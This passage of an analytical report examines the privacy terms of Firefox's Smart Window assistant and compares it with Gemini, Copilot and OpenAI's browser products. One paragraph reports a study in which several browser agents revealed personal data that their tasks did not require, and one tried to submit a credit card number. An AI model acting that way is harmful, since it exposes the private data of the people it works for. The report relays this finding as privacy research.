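| Contract | The company needs the data to provide the service | Answering questions, keeping Smart Window working | Stop using the feature, but not object to this processing alone |
| Consent | The user has freely agreed to a specific use | Tasks the user requests, sharing chat logs | Refuse, or withdraw consent later |
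| Legitimate interest | The company has a good reason that the user's interests don't outweigh | Personalization, improving features | Object, after which Mozilla must stop unless it has compelling grounds |

Mozilla lists two or three legal bases for most purposes without matching them to particular types of data. A user therefore can't tell whether Mozilla processes their location under the contract or for personalization, and they can object only in the second case.

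For memories, Mozilla relies on consent when users ask Smart Window to remember something or deliberately give it information. Memories that Firefox infers from browsing history involve neither, so they presumably rest on legitimate interest. The legal basis affects the default settings because consent under the GDPR requires a clear action by the user, and a pre-checked box doesn't count. Under legitimate interest, Mozilla can turn learning on by default and let users object by turning it off.

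The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, religion, sexuality and similar subjects, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to process it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that data about website visits can fall under these rules if it reveals such information. Mozilla may therefore need the user's explicit consent when Firefox sends the title of a clinic's booking page to create memories. Its filter for sensitive memories runs too late to solve this. The notice doesn't mention explicit consent for health data, though Mozilla might argue that users consent during setup.

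The legal basis for labeling sampled chats is also unclear. Mozilla mentions consent for chat logs that users choose to share, but users don't opt in to having a model label their conversations. The most likely basis is legitimate interest, in which case a French user could object.

Users can also request a copy of their data, correct it, ask Mozilla to delete it, or complain to a regulator, which in France is the CNIL. Mozilla promises to complete deletion requests for Firefox data within 30 days, except for interaction data, which it deletes on the 90-day schedule. Its data protection officer for Europe is a firm in Brussels. Mozilla's *Information for EU, EEA, Swiss, California, Connecticut, Virginia and Utah users* extends some of these rights beyond Europe, giving all users the right to access their data and to know who receives it.

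A user who asks Mozilla for old chats should get very little, since the saved copies are already on the user's computer. Asking who received the data could be more useful, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients, not just categories such as "partners". A French user could therefore ask Mozilla which company runs Qwen or Mistral Small 4.

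### Who is responsible for the data

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An accounting firm that runs another company's payroll is typically a processor.

Mozilla appears to be the controller for Smart Window because it chooses the models, writes the instructions and decides what to do with the data. The model provider appears to be a processor because it receives prompts to answer Mozilla's requests and must follow its instructions. Mozilla doesn't use either term in the Smart Window documents, so this is an inference from how the system works.

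The distinction between controller and processor helps users, who have no contract with Mistral. The GDPR requires a contract that limits the processor to the controller's instructions and provides for deletion and audits. If Mistral kept prompts against Mozilla's instructions, a French user could complain about Mozilla as well as Mistral. A provider that used the prompts for its own purposes, such as training a model, would become a controller for that use and need its own lawful basis.

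The user's search engine and any company that runs a remote custom endpoint are probably controllers, since their own privacy notices apply. Exa's role is less clear because Mozilla calls it a partner but doesn't describe their agreement.

As controller, Mozilla is also responsible for transfers abroad. According to the Firefox notice, Mozilla's servers are in the United States. A question from a user in Paris may therefore pass through the United States before it reaches Mistral, unless Mozilla runs the Smart Window proxy elsewhere. For such transfers, Mozilla uses safeguards such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, and users can request copies.

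### The "perpetual, irrevocable" license

Under the Smart Window Terms, users keep ownership of their "Inputs" but give Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license" to use, modify, adapt or share them. The license applies "solely as necessary to respond to your query" and provide the answer.

The license never ends, but Mozilla can still delete prompts because the license lets it use them without requiring it to keep them. Once Mozilla has answered Claire's question about sneakers and deleted the prompt, it has nothing left to use. Mozilla needs some permission because it copies the question into a longer prompt and passes it to another company. Making the license irrevocable may also stop a user from claiming later that an old answer infringes copyright by quoting their question.

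The clause still understandably worries people, because "perpetual" and "irrevocable" sound like permanent possession, while answering a question takes seconds. Mozilla's accounts terms are also milder, giving it a license to use uploaded content "to provide the Services" that is neither perpetual nor irrevocable.

The license for answers is looser than the one for questions. Mozilla transfers its rights in the answers to the user but keeps a perpetual license, not limited to one query, "so that it can continue providing you with Smart Window". An answer can be as private as a question, for example if it summarizes a medical letter. Mozilla could argue that improving the assistant is part of continuing to provide it. However, the license does not cancel Mozilla's promise in the Privacy Notice not to retain chat logs without permission, or a French user's right to have personal data deleted.

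It is unclear whether the license covers everything in a prompt. Mozilla defines inputs as material "provided or selected by you", but the model often selects the history results and pages. For that material, Mozilla may have to rely on the Privacy Notice alone.

Users also guarantee that they have all the permissions needed for their inputs. Someone who asks Smart Window to summarize a colleague's email is therefore promising that it is allowed to use the email, though few people are likely to check this first.

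### The 2025 dispute over Firefox's terms

Mozilla had removed a similar license from Firefox less than a year before it published the Smart Window Terms. It introduced terms of use for the browser in February 2025. Before that, it had relied on its open-source license and public commitments, according to Mozilla's *Introducing a terms of use and updated privacy notice for Firefox*.

In *Firefox ToS* on Mozilla's bug tracker, the user 5i13ghzt462u asked why Mozilla now needed a "nonexclusive, royalty-free, worldwide license" to information that people typed into Firefox. The original clause allowed Mozilla to use this information to help people "navigate, experience, and interact with online content".

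Mozilla had also removed a promise from its privacy FAQ. Neowin's *Mozilla shifts its stance on user data protection* quotes Mozilla's earlier answer to whether it sold personal data as "Nope. Never have, never will". Together, the two changes made the license look more threatening. One reader commenting on LWN's *Terms of use and privacy changes for Firefox* (2025) assumed that Mozilla would train AI on what they typed, although the clause did not mention AI training.

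Another reader quoted the argument that a hammer's manufacturer doesn't hammer the nails, so Mozilla shouldn't need a license when someone uses its browser. This is a good argument for software that runs on the user's computer, but it is weaker for Smart Window, because Mozilla's server handles each request to a model on its menu.

Mozilla replied within days with *An update on our terms of use*, which limited the license to "doing as you request with the content you input in Firefox" and added that Mozilla gained no ownership of that content. Mozilla also removed a reference to its Acceptable Use Policy, saying the reference had caused confusion. Wheeler (2025) recorded the new wording on 1 March in *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input*.

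Mozilla did not restore its promise not to sell data at that point, explaining that some laws define a sale very broadly. In California, giving another business access to data in exchange for something valuable other than money can count as a sale. Mozilla shares some data with partners for advertising on the New Tab page and sponsored search suggestions, after removing identifying details, combining it with other users' data or using other privacy technology. It said it did not sell data "in the way that most people think about" selling. The explanation is plausible, but it also means the old promise was too absolute for a company with an advertising business.

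By 10 June 2025, Mozilla had removed the license from the Firefox terms altogether. According to its *Firefox Terms of Use FAQ*, Mozilla concluded that the Privacy Notice already covered the permissions it needed. A later version of Mozilla's privacy FAQ again includes a promise about selling data, "We never sell your personal data", but omits the earlier explanation of what counts as a sale.

The April 2026 Smart Window Terms include a license to what users enter and a reference to the Acceptable Use Policy, both of which Mozilla had removed from the Firefox terms. Mozilla has a better reason for a license this time, but it did not reuse the plainer wording from March 2025, and it added the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" to the license.

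### How Mozilla can change the terms

Mozilla can change the Smart Window Privacy Notice by posting a new version with a new date. It promises a more prominent announcement only for substantive changes.

The Smart Window Terms have no general procedure for changes. Mozilla promises to tell users only if it sets new usage limits, ends the feature, or ends their access to it. Other changes probably fall under the Firefox terms, which let Mozilla post the new text and treat continued use as acceptance. Mozilla could therefore try to widen the license without notifying users directly, although American courts don't always enforce changes that users had no reasonable chance to notice. None of these documents sets a minimum notice period.

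Mozilla has sometimes done more than the terms require. When it changed the Firefox Privacy Notice, effective 17 December 2025, it published a summary of what was new, including search suggestions from its own servers (Mozilla, 2025).

French users have extra protection. If Mozilla relies on consent, it must ask again before using their data for a new purpose, and silence doesn't count as agreement. French consumer law also limits a company's ability to change a service unilaterally.

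Deletion limits the harm new terms could do, because Mozilla can't apply them to prompts it no longer has. Chats saved on the user's computer are more exposed, because a future version of Firefox could process them in new ways, much as the labeling system already processes some chats after they are saved.

### What a court or the police could obtain

Mozilla hands over user data when the law requires it, but it interprets requests narrowly and opposes those it considers unlawful or too broad, according to Mozilla's *Transparency*. Mozilla's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 lists 23 subpoenas and one search warrant. Mozilla produced data in response to seven of the subpoenas and the warrant. For national security requests, the report gives only a range of 0 to 249.

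Those figures predate Smart Window. Mozilla has since switched to annual reports (*2025 Transparency Reports*, 2026), so full figures for 2026 will probably not appear until 2027.

If the police asked about Claire, Mozilla might have to give them her email address, the devices connected to her account and her login times, all of which it may hold under its accounts privacy notice. It might also have usage data and server logs showing when she used the assistant. If she had sent a chat as feedback, Mozilla might have to hand that over too, provided it could find the chat.

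Mozilla should not have the text of her other chats. In 2018, a Mozilla representative told Canada's parliament that the company largely could not answer police requests about web browsing because it did not collect that data (openparliament.ca, 2018). This is still mostly true of stored data, but with Smart Window, Mozilla's servers now briefly process page titles, searches and page text.

A court could therefore try to order Mozilla to start copying someone's prompts as they arrive. The proxy would be an obvious place to do this. Mozilla reported no wiretap orders in the second half of 2024. The 2025 order against OpenAI was different because it required the company to keep chats it already stored.

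The information a government can request also depends on the type of demand. In its report on government requests in late 2025, OpenAI explains that the US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request content, but can use national security letters only to request limited information about a user's identity. Mozilla could answer such a letter from account records alone.

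The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, restricts when service providers can share private messages with the government or anyone else. Mozilla has supported these protections in court. It is less certain how they apply to conversations with AI assistants, which did not exist when Congress wrote the law.

The police would probably learn much more from Claire's own computer, which holds her saved chats and memories. In a lawsuit, the other side could also ask a court to make her produce relevant chats. She is normally free to delete them, but doing so after she learns of the case could count as destroying evidence.

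## How far outsiders can check the promises

Mozilla's *Data Collection*, which sets rules for the company's own developers, counts any Firefox feature that connects to a Mozilla server as data collection, even if Mozilla keeps nothing. Reviewers must treat the data as if Mozilla might keep it, so that outsiders can check Firefox's privacy "without relying on retention commitments".

The rules are stricter for browsing data, such as which sites people visit and what they do there. Even Mozilla shouldn't be able to learn this. Mozilla wants Firefox to protect it with guarantees that outsiders can confirm from the source code or from cryptography.

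Smart Window's main privacy promises are hard for outsiders to check because they concern data retention. Mozilla promises not to save conversations, and Mistral agrees to zero data retention.

### The approved methods and the exceptions

Mozilla approves four methods for providing a verifiable guarantee:

- **On-device processing:** The data never leaves the computer. Mozilla wants developers to use this wherever possible.
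- **End-to-end encryption:** Only the user's own devices can decrypt the data. Firefox uses this to sync bookmarks, history and passwords through Mozilla's servers.
- **Oblivious HTTP:** A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from the server that reads the request.
- **DAP/Prio:** Mozilla calculates totals across many users, such as how many visited a page with a known fault, without seeing any individual's data.

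It also lists four exceptions, in which Firefox may send Mozilla information about a website without such a guarantee:

- The user has given specific opt-in consent, for example to send a crash report that happens to contain web addresses.
- The user takes an explicit action, such as reporting a broken site.
- Firefox has a feature for a particular, widely used site. For example, Mozilla learns that people visit Google to search.
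- The user visits one of Mozilla's own websites.

### Whether Smart Window meets the standard

Smart Window uses none of the four methods to protect a prompt sent to a model on Mozilla's menu. Firefox encrypts the prompt on its way to the Mozilla proxy, but the proxy decrypts it, so the prompt is not end-to-end encrypted as Mozilla defines the term. The proxy also receives the user's IP address and account. Some parts of Smart Window meet the standard, such as the small local model that separates chats from searches.

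Smart Window therefore has to rely on the exceptions. They cover ordinary chats fairly well, because the user has turned the feature on and typed a question. They fit less well for history results and pages that the model requests without the user asking for them.

Memories are the hardest case. Firefox sends page titles and searches in the background without an explicit action by the user, so Mozilla has to rely on the consent users gave when they set up Smart Window. That consent would cover months of browsing, whereas a crash report is a single disclosure. Mozilla also seems to rely on legitimate interest rather than consent as its legal basis for memories, which makes it harder to argue that users specifically opted in.

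Mozilla describes its exceptions as "generally unsurprising and self-explanatory". The OMG! Ubuntu reviewer who found months-old searches among their memories was certainly surprised.

The labels that a model gives to sampled chats may also conflict with Mozilla's rules for ordinary usage data. Mozilla generally limits this data to technical details and how people use Firefox's own buttons and menus. It excludes interactions with web content because they reveal browsing data. A chat's topic label comes from the chat's content, which often includes web pages.

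Mozilla's *Data Collection* did not mention Smart Window in the version that came with Firefox 149, the last release before the gradual rollout began, though Mozilla may have added it since. Mozilla does revise the document. In August 2025 it had a fifth exception, for the news feed on the New Tab page, which Mozilla was looking into removing by using Oblivious HTTP. That exception was gone by February 2026. Smart Window deserves its own entry because it sends far more data than any of the listed examples, even though Mozilla could argue that the opt-in exception already covers it.

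Mozilla employees decide whether a feature follows the rules. Software flags common changes, such as new usage measurements, and code reviewers have to spot the rest. On a wiki page titled *Data Collection*, Mozilla lists ten "data stewards" from teams across the company and commits to making its data collection decisions public. Outsiders can therefore follow some of the reasoning, but the review is not independent.

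### Which claims outsiders can test

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox doesn't create memories from private windows | Source code and network traffic | Very little |
| Firefox saves chats and memories on the computer | Source code and the saved files | That Mozilla has no other copy |
| The model provider doesn't see the user's IP address | Network traffic shows that Firefox sends the prompt to Mozilla | That Mozilla doesn't pass the address on |
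| Mozilla keeps no chat logs without permission | The published code for the proxy | That Mozilla runs this code with suitable log settings |
| Mozilla doesn't train models on chats | Nothing directly | Mozilla |
| Mistral keeps no prompts or answers | Nothing directly | Mistral, and a contract that isn't public |
| Exa keeps no user data | Nothing directly | Exa and Mozilla |

The claims about the browser are the easiest to check because Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, including the Smart Window components that search browsing history, choose tools and create memories. People who doubt that Mozilla's download matches this code can compile Firefox themselves, and the Linux distribution Debian builds its own version.

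Mozilla can change some of Firefox's instructions and settings between releases, so reading the source code isn't enough to check every promise. Researchers can inspect these files because they are downloaded to the user's computer, but their findings may be out of date a week later.

The proxy is harder to check. Mozilla publishes the proxy's code, and the README refers developers to separate configuration files for the proxy and for LiteLLM. A server's operator can change its configuration without publishing the change, and nobody outside Mozilla can confirm which version is running or what it logs. The published code is still useful, because a function that saved every prompt would be a clear warning sign.

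Whether a model provider or the search company Exa deletes data depends entirely on the company's contract and its honesty. According to Fast Company Middle East, Mozilla "emphasizes that Exa doesn't retain user data". This claim goes further than Mozilla's support article, which gives no retention period for Exa. The claim also leaves unclear whether "user data" includes queries sent without an account or IP address.

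### A test that users can run

A technically able user can see what Firefox sends by adapting a method from Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a study of AI extensions for Chrome. The researchers used mitmproxy, a free program that sits between the browser and the internet and records the traffic in readable form. For Smart Window, the test could work like this:

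1. Create a new Firefox profile, route its traffic through mitmproxy, and install mitmproxy's certificate so that Firefox accepts the connection.
2. Sign in with a test account, turn on Smart Window and choose a model from the menu.
3. Find four obscure web pages, each with an unusual phrase in its title. Open the first in the current tab and the second in another tab. Visit the third in a classic window and close it, then visit the fourth in a private window.
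4. Ask the assistant about the first page. Search everything Firefox sent to Mozilla for the four phrases.
5. Keep browsing with Smart Window open until Firefox creates memories, then search again.
6. Turn off memories and usage data, and repeat the test to see what changes.

The phrase from the current tab should appear in the prompt. The third page's title might appear when Firefox searches the history or creates memories. If the phrase from the private window appears at all, Mozilla has broken one of its clearest promises.

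Vekaria and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes to test each extension and 15 to analyze the results. They warn that the recording contains everything the browser sends, which may include passwords. Testers should use a fresh profile and remove the certificate afterwards.

People who only want to see the prompt can more simply connect Smart Window to a custom endpoint on their own computer and have it save each request. In Mozilla's June 2026 code, Firefox reads the endpoint's address from the `browser.smartwindow.customEndpoint` setting. But Mozilla can write different instructions for different models, so this prompt may not match the one Mistral Small 4 receives.

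Neither version shows what happens after the prompt reaches Mozilla. A company that deletes the prompt immediately and one that keeps it for ten years look the same from the user's computer. The test also can't show which company runs the model.

Even for the browser, one test that finds nothing doesn't prove much about rare events. Firefox sends only a sample of chats for labeling, so a tester might need many conversations before seeing one sent. Mitmproxy also can't read requests that have a second layer of encryption, including those sent through Oblivious HTTP. To check these, the tester has to go back to the source code.

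Asking the assistant what it remembers doesn't reliably test deletion either. It might reveal stored information that the assistant uses in its answers, but not a copy in a log or backup. Vekaria and colleagues deleted chats and memories between experiments but acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the companies had also deleted the data from their servers.

### What independent audits have found

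Researchers published several audits of AI assistants in 2025 and 2026, but none seems to have covered Smart Window, and some came too early to include it.

The closest comparison is *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a study of browser assistant extensions. The first version, from March 2025, covered ten extensions, and the final version, from August, covered nine. In the first version, the researchers tested each extension on 20 websites, ten of which were private spaces such as a university health portal, an email account and a tax website. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then asked a follow-up question.

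Several extensions sent the full text of private pages to their own servers. One of them, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's website. It sent users' questions to Google Analytics as well.

Another extension, Harpa, told users on its Chrome Web Store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata". The researchers found that it collected health records, student records and private messages. A traffic audit can therefore disprove a promise about collection. Mozilla's most important promises are about retention, so an equally careful audit of Smart Window would not show whether Mozilla keeps them.

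The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They pretended to be a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who loved horse sports, and asked yes-or-no questions about these traits. In the final version, Monica and Sider used all five traits, even in a new tab. This result is less convincing than the traffic data because, in the first version, both assistants answered "yes" to some questions before the researchers had revealed any traits, so some later answers may have been guesses.

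Two extensions had safeguards that Mozilla could copy. Perplexity's sent only the page's address and had its own server fetch the page, so it couldn't see pages that required the user's login. Wiseone's asked for consent on each new website. In Mozilla's April 2026 code, Firefox used the user's logins when it loaded pages from their browsing history. Perplexity's method would stop Smart Window from summarizing an email or a bank statement, so a reasonable compromise would be to ask the user before the assistant reads a logged-in page.

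A separate academic study looked at eight browser agents, which can click and fill out forms for the user. They included Perplexity Comet and Claude for Chrome. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, the researchers found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every product. Seven of the eight used a model on a remote server and sent it information about the pages users visited.

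The researchers gave the agents a fictitious identity to see what they would reveal to websites. Three agents disclosed personal information that the task didn't require, and three did so when a website withheld content until they provided it. One tried to submit a credit card number. These results could become relevant to Smart Window because Mozilla is working on form filling.

Other audits cover chatbots rather than browser assistants. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) recorded the network traffic of the 20 most popular AI chatbots. It found analytics services on 17 and advertising services on 12, according to PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*. Only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies, although Gemini contacted Google's own analytics service.

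*FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited memory in five commercial AI agents, including Gemini and Replika. It used synthetic accounts and an automated browser to submit prompts under three memory settings. A similar experiment could test whether Smart Window stops using a memory after the user deletes it, but not whether a server still has the data.

In Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, Mozilla executive Adam Fishman said that Anthropic's Claude Opus had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox's code in two weeks. This suggests that checking each new version of Smart Window's code could take much less work with AI, although the review looked for security flaws and wasn't a privacy audit. Outside reviewers, whether human or AI, still can't see how Mozilla has configured the proxy.

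An auditor would need Mozilla's cooperation to check the proxy properly. Mozilla could let an outside firm inspect the running software, log settings and provider contracts, and publish the results. A published audit would be much better evidence than a support article, though it would only show what the firm found at the time.

### Running the model on the user's computer

Some designs would require much less trust from users. The simplest is to run the model on the user's computer. Firefox would download the model once, give it the question and any relevant pages, and display the answer. Neither Mozilla nor a model provider would receive the prompt, and anyone could confirm this by watching the network traffic.

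Firefox already runs AI models locally for smaller tasks. In *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (2025), an engineer who helped build the server side of Smart Window describes a local model that writes descriptions of images in PDFs. It has 180 million parameters, takes up less than 200 MB and needs a couple of seconds on a laptop. Mistral Small 4 has about 660 times as many parameters. The engineer concluded that complex conversations and questions requiring broad knowledge still needed a server.

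*In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It describes a browser extension that combines a small language model with a statistical model of the user's behavior and runs entirely on the user's computer. In a three-week study with 18 people, the extension made searching more efficient. The study was small, though, and suggesting searches is easier than comparing five long product pages.

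Mozilla doesn't pay for each answer from a local model, so accounts and daily limits are not an obstacle. However, users need a fairly powerful computer and will usually get worse answers. Mozilla already lets them connect a local model, so the remaining step would be to include a good one that works without setup.

### Separating the user from the question

Oblivious HTTP, or OHTTP, lets a server read a request without learning whose computer sent it:

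1. Firefox encrypts the request so that only the destination server can read it.
2. Firefox sends the encrypted request to a relay. Mozilla uses one run by the company Fastly.
3. The relay forwards the request without the user's IP address.
4. The server decrypts the request and sends an encrypted answer back through the relay.

The relay forwards each request without being able to read it, and withholds the sender's identity from the server, which can read the request. The two companies that run the relay and the server could still link requests to senders by combining their records.

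Smart Window's current proxy separates a user's identity from their requests only for the model provider, not for Mozilla. A relay alone wouldn't change this, because the account token Mozilla uses to enforce its daily limits would still identify the user.

Anonymous tokens could solve this problem. Each day, Firefox would generate a batch of random tokens, and Mozilla would check the user's account and sign the tokens without seeing their contents. This technique is called a blind signature. Firefox would then attach one token to each request. Mozilla could confirm that it had signed the token and that nobody had used it before, but could not tell which account it belonged to. Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, works similarly.

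The text of the prompt is a harder problem. Mozilla requires a privacy expert to check that OHTTP requests contain nothing identifying, including details that are harmless alone but could identify someone in combination. Nobody can check this in advance for questions users write themselves. In the invented example, Mozilla would no longer see Claire's account if it used OHTTP, but it could still read her name and town on the shop's page. OHTTP would protect her much better if she asked a general question about sneakers.

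### Proving what the server runs

Confidential computing deals with the content itself. It uses special hardware to keep the owner of a server from reading the data it processes:

1. The server loads the model and its software into a protected area of the hardware, whose memory the server's owner can't read.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
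3. Firefox checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code. If someone has changed the software, the hashes won't match.
4. Firefox encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.
5. The software produces the answer and encrypts it for the user.

If the published code doesn't save prompts, the attestation is good evidence that the server doesn't save them either. Users still have to trust the manufacturer, and someone has to read the code carefully. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken this kind of protection.

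The technology is already in use. Nvidia offers it on its H100 and Blackwell chips, and the browser company Brave began testing it for its own assistant in November 2025. In *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox*, the engineer puts the slowdown at "often less than 5%". The bigger obstacle in late 2025 was that the standard interface for hosted models did not support the technology. The engineer hoped this would change, and wrote that server-side AI should come with "strong privacy guarantees, not just promises".

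Confidential computing would work well with accounts and daily limits, because the Mozilla proxy could check the user's token, count the request and forward an encrypted prompt that it can't read. Mozilla would have to move any step that needs the text, such as converting it for a particular model, into the protected area. Mozilla would also need to add confidential computing to its list of approved methods, which did not include it as of Firefox 149.

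Mozilla's proxy supports Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity, which help a server confirm that a request comes from a genuine app on a phone. Smart Window users have no equivalent way to confirm that Mozilla's server is running the published code.

Mistral Small 4 would be a good model to start with because Mistral publishes its weights. Mozilla could run it on rented hardware that supports attestation, without waiting for Mistral to offer this. To do the same with Gemini, Mozilla would need Google's cooperation.

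## Terms of the assistants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity

Google and Microsoft tell users that they save conversations for 18 months by default, and both offer settings for deleting them sooner or keeping them out of model training. OpenAI also saves ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Perplexity appears to save conversations too, but it is less clear for how long.

Two of the four products changed in 2026. In May, Microsoft retired Copilot Mode, a separate AI mode in its Edge browser, and built its features into Edge itself. In August, OpenAI closed its ChatGPT Atlas browser and moved the browsing features to the ChatGPT desktop app and extensions for Chrome. Gemini in Chrome is still available. Perplexity's Comet browser probably still exists, but most of the reporting on its data handling dates from late 2025, so its terms may have changed.

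### Gemini in Chrome

Google applies the same terms to Gemini in Chrome as to its Gemini website and phone apps. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is dated 13 October, and Google updated the accompanying questions and answers on 26 October.

When someone uses Gemini in Chrome, Google receives the content and address of the current tab and any other tabs the user has shared. If the user asks for a page they visited earlier, Google also collects the relevant addresses from their history. Google warns that some of the page content "might not be visible to you".

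If Claire asked about sneakers with the clinic's page open, Gemini in Chrome would apparently collect the page's text, unless she had stopped sharing the tab. Smart Window would send the text only if the model requested it.

How long Google keeps a chat depends mainly on a setting called Keep activity. The setting is presumably on for most people, since Google explains how to turn it off and gives a default deletion period for saved chats.

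| Data | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats with Keep activity on | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats with Keep activity off, and temporary chats | 72 hours |
| Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years |
| Page content from Chrome | "Temporarily", with no period given |
| How often someone uses Gemini | Until they delete their Google account |

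Deleting page content early gives users only limited protection. Google leaves the page's text out of the user's saved activity but saves Gemini's answer. If Claire asks for a summary of a page about recovering from knee surgery, Google could keep the summary for 18 months after it has deleted the page's text.

Google stores these chats in the user's account, so it can link them to a named person. It also saves a general location, based on the user's IP address or the home and work addresses in their account. Before storing the location, Google widens it to an area of more than 3 square kilometers with at least 1,000 users, so that the location doesn't identify the user on its own.

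Google uses chats to train its AI models when Keep activity is on, but it trains on audio, video and shared screens from its voice feature only if the user agrees. Users can opt out of training by turning Keep activity off, but they then lose their saved history and some features, including tasks that Gemini carries out in a remote browser and the connection to Gmail and other Google Workspace apps. Even with Keep activity off, Google may turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services, and no Gemini setting controls this.

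Human reviewers, including staff at outside companies that work for Google, read some of the chats. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to these companies, and advises users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the reviewed copy. If Claire asked her question on 5 December 2026, the chat would disappear from her account in June 2028, but a reviewed copy could last until about the end of 2029.

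Google doesn't train on temporary chats or use them to personalize later answers, and it keeps them for only 72 hours. It says it needs this time to respond, protect its users and recover from system failures. Human reviewers may still read a temporary chat for safety reasons. If someone turns off Keep activity and then sends feedback, Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of their chats. It can use these to develop its models and keep them for up to three years. Mozilla says it keeps Smart Window feedback for one year.

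Google doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. But if someone adds a product, such as shoes, to their Google shopping basket from Gemini, Google saves this in Google Wallet and may use it for ads, depending on their settings.

For users in the European Union, Google relies on legitimate interest to train its models on chats. A French user can therefore object under the GDPR as well as change the setting. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature, which uses past chats to personalize answers. It warns that these chats may include sensitive information.

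### Copilot in Edge

Microsoft announced in *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (13 May 2026) that its AI assistant, Copilot, could now compare information across open tabs for all Edge users, and base answers on their browsing history and past chats. More people will probably give Copilot access to this data, because they no longer have to turn on a separate mode first.

Older descriptions suggest that Edge shares some browsing data even when the question doesn't call for it. According to the forum guide *Enable or Disable Allow Microsoft to access page content for Microsoft Edge*, when a user makes a request such as "Help me plan a trip to Manhattan", Edge sends the current page's address and title with the question and earlier conversation. Smart Window does much the same with the active tab. If a user asks about a PDF, Edge can send the document's content, according to an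 old Microsoft support page. Edge has a setting that controls whether Copilot can read pages, but the details may have changed since the May update.

Microsoft states in its undated privacy FAQ for Copilot that it saves conversations by default and keeps them and any uploaded files for 18 months. Users can delete single conversations or their whole history at any time. Copilot Vision lets the assistant see a user's screen or camera. Microsoft doesn't store images shared this way after the session or train on them, although it may save a transcript of the conversation.

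For someone who has signed in, Microsoft keeps the conversations with the user's account. It trains its models on them by default, but makes exceptions for several groups:

- people who haven't signed in
- signed-in users under 18
- people with work or school accounts
- people who use Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps with a Personal or Family subscription
- users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam.

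France is not on the list, so it is unclear whether Microsoft trains on French users' data. Microsoft stated on an older product page, *Copilot in Edge*, that it was not training on consumer data from the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area "at this time". It may have started since then or left those countries out of the FAQ by mistake. A French user who objects to training would be safer checking the setting than relying on the older page.

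Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details before training. This should help when a page greets Claire by name, but less when the combination of her job, town and planned operation could identify her.

Unlike Google, Microsoft lets users refuse training and still keep their history and personalized answers. It offers separate switches for training on text and on voice conversations. The opt-out covers only training, so Microsoft may still use the conversations for "general product or system improvements", advertising, security and legal compliance.

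Advertising is the clearest difference between Copilot and Gemini. If a user allows personalized ads and leaves Copilot's personalization on, Microsoft uses their conversation history to help choose ads. Claire's question about black sneakers could lead to shoe ads. Her clinic visit should be less likely to affect the ads she sees, because Microsoft designs Copilot's personalization to avoid health information outside a separate, optional health feature. Copilot doesn't show personalized ads to signed-in users under 18.

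People at Microsoft may review conversations to improve the product or investigate suspected violations of its rules, and users can't opt out. Outside research organizations can also help review conversation logs, for example to study how people search for extremist material. Microsoft has a reasonable argument that abusers would be the first to use an opt-out. That argument is weaker for reviews meant only to improve the product, but the FAQ lists no separate opt-out for them.

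Using Copilot without signing in gives users some of the benefits of a temporary mode, since Microsoft doesn't personalize answers or train on those conversations, though it may still store some data. An InPrivate window, Edge's private browsing mode, mainly limits what the browser saves on the computer, so it doesn't necessarily change how Microsoft handles a chat.

### OpenAI after Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the company was moving Atlas's features into a desktop "super app" while cutting side projects. OpenAI told users about the closure in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* and gave them about 30 days to export their bookmarks before Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026.

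Some of Atlas' privacy terms were better than Smart Window's. Its optional "browser memories" resembled Firefox's memories, but deleting the browsing history also deleted the memories based on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. Firefox keeps the memories when the history is deleted. OpenAI deleted page content immediately after summarizing it, and the summaries within seven days. People with macOS 26 could have pages summarized on their own computers, so OpenAI's servers didn't receive the pages.

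OpenAI's training terms for Atlas were easy to misread. At launch, Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that OpenAI would not train its models on Atlas browsing data by default. This was correct for pages that people only visited. But if a user attached a page to a question in the sidebar, the ordinary ChatGPT training setting applied, and OpenAI could train on the page if the user had left that setting on.

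Former Atlas users may still have data to delete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* states that deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete Atlas memories or cookies, and that users shouldn't assume uninstalling the browser deletes them. It directs users to OpenAI's privacy portal or support team.

Atlas has more than one replacement:

- The ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows has a built-in browser. It keeps its own cookies and history, separate from the user's Chrome profile.
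- The Codex Chrome extension lets Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer tasks, use websites where the user is already logged in.
- The ChatGPT extension for Chrome adds a side chat. According to TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*, users can ask it about their open tabs, highlighted text or a YouTube video.

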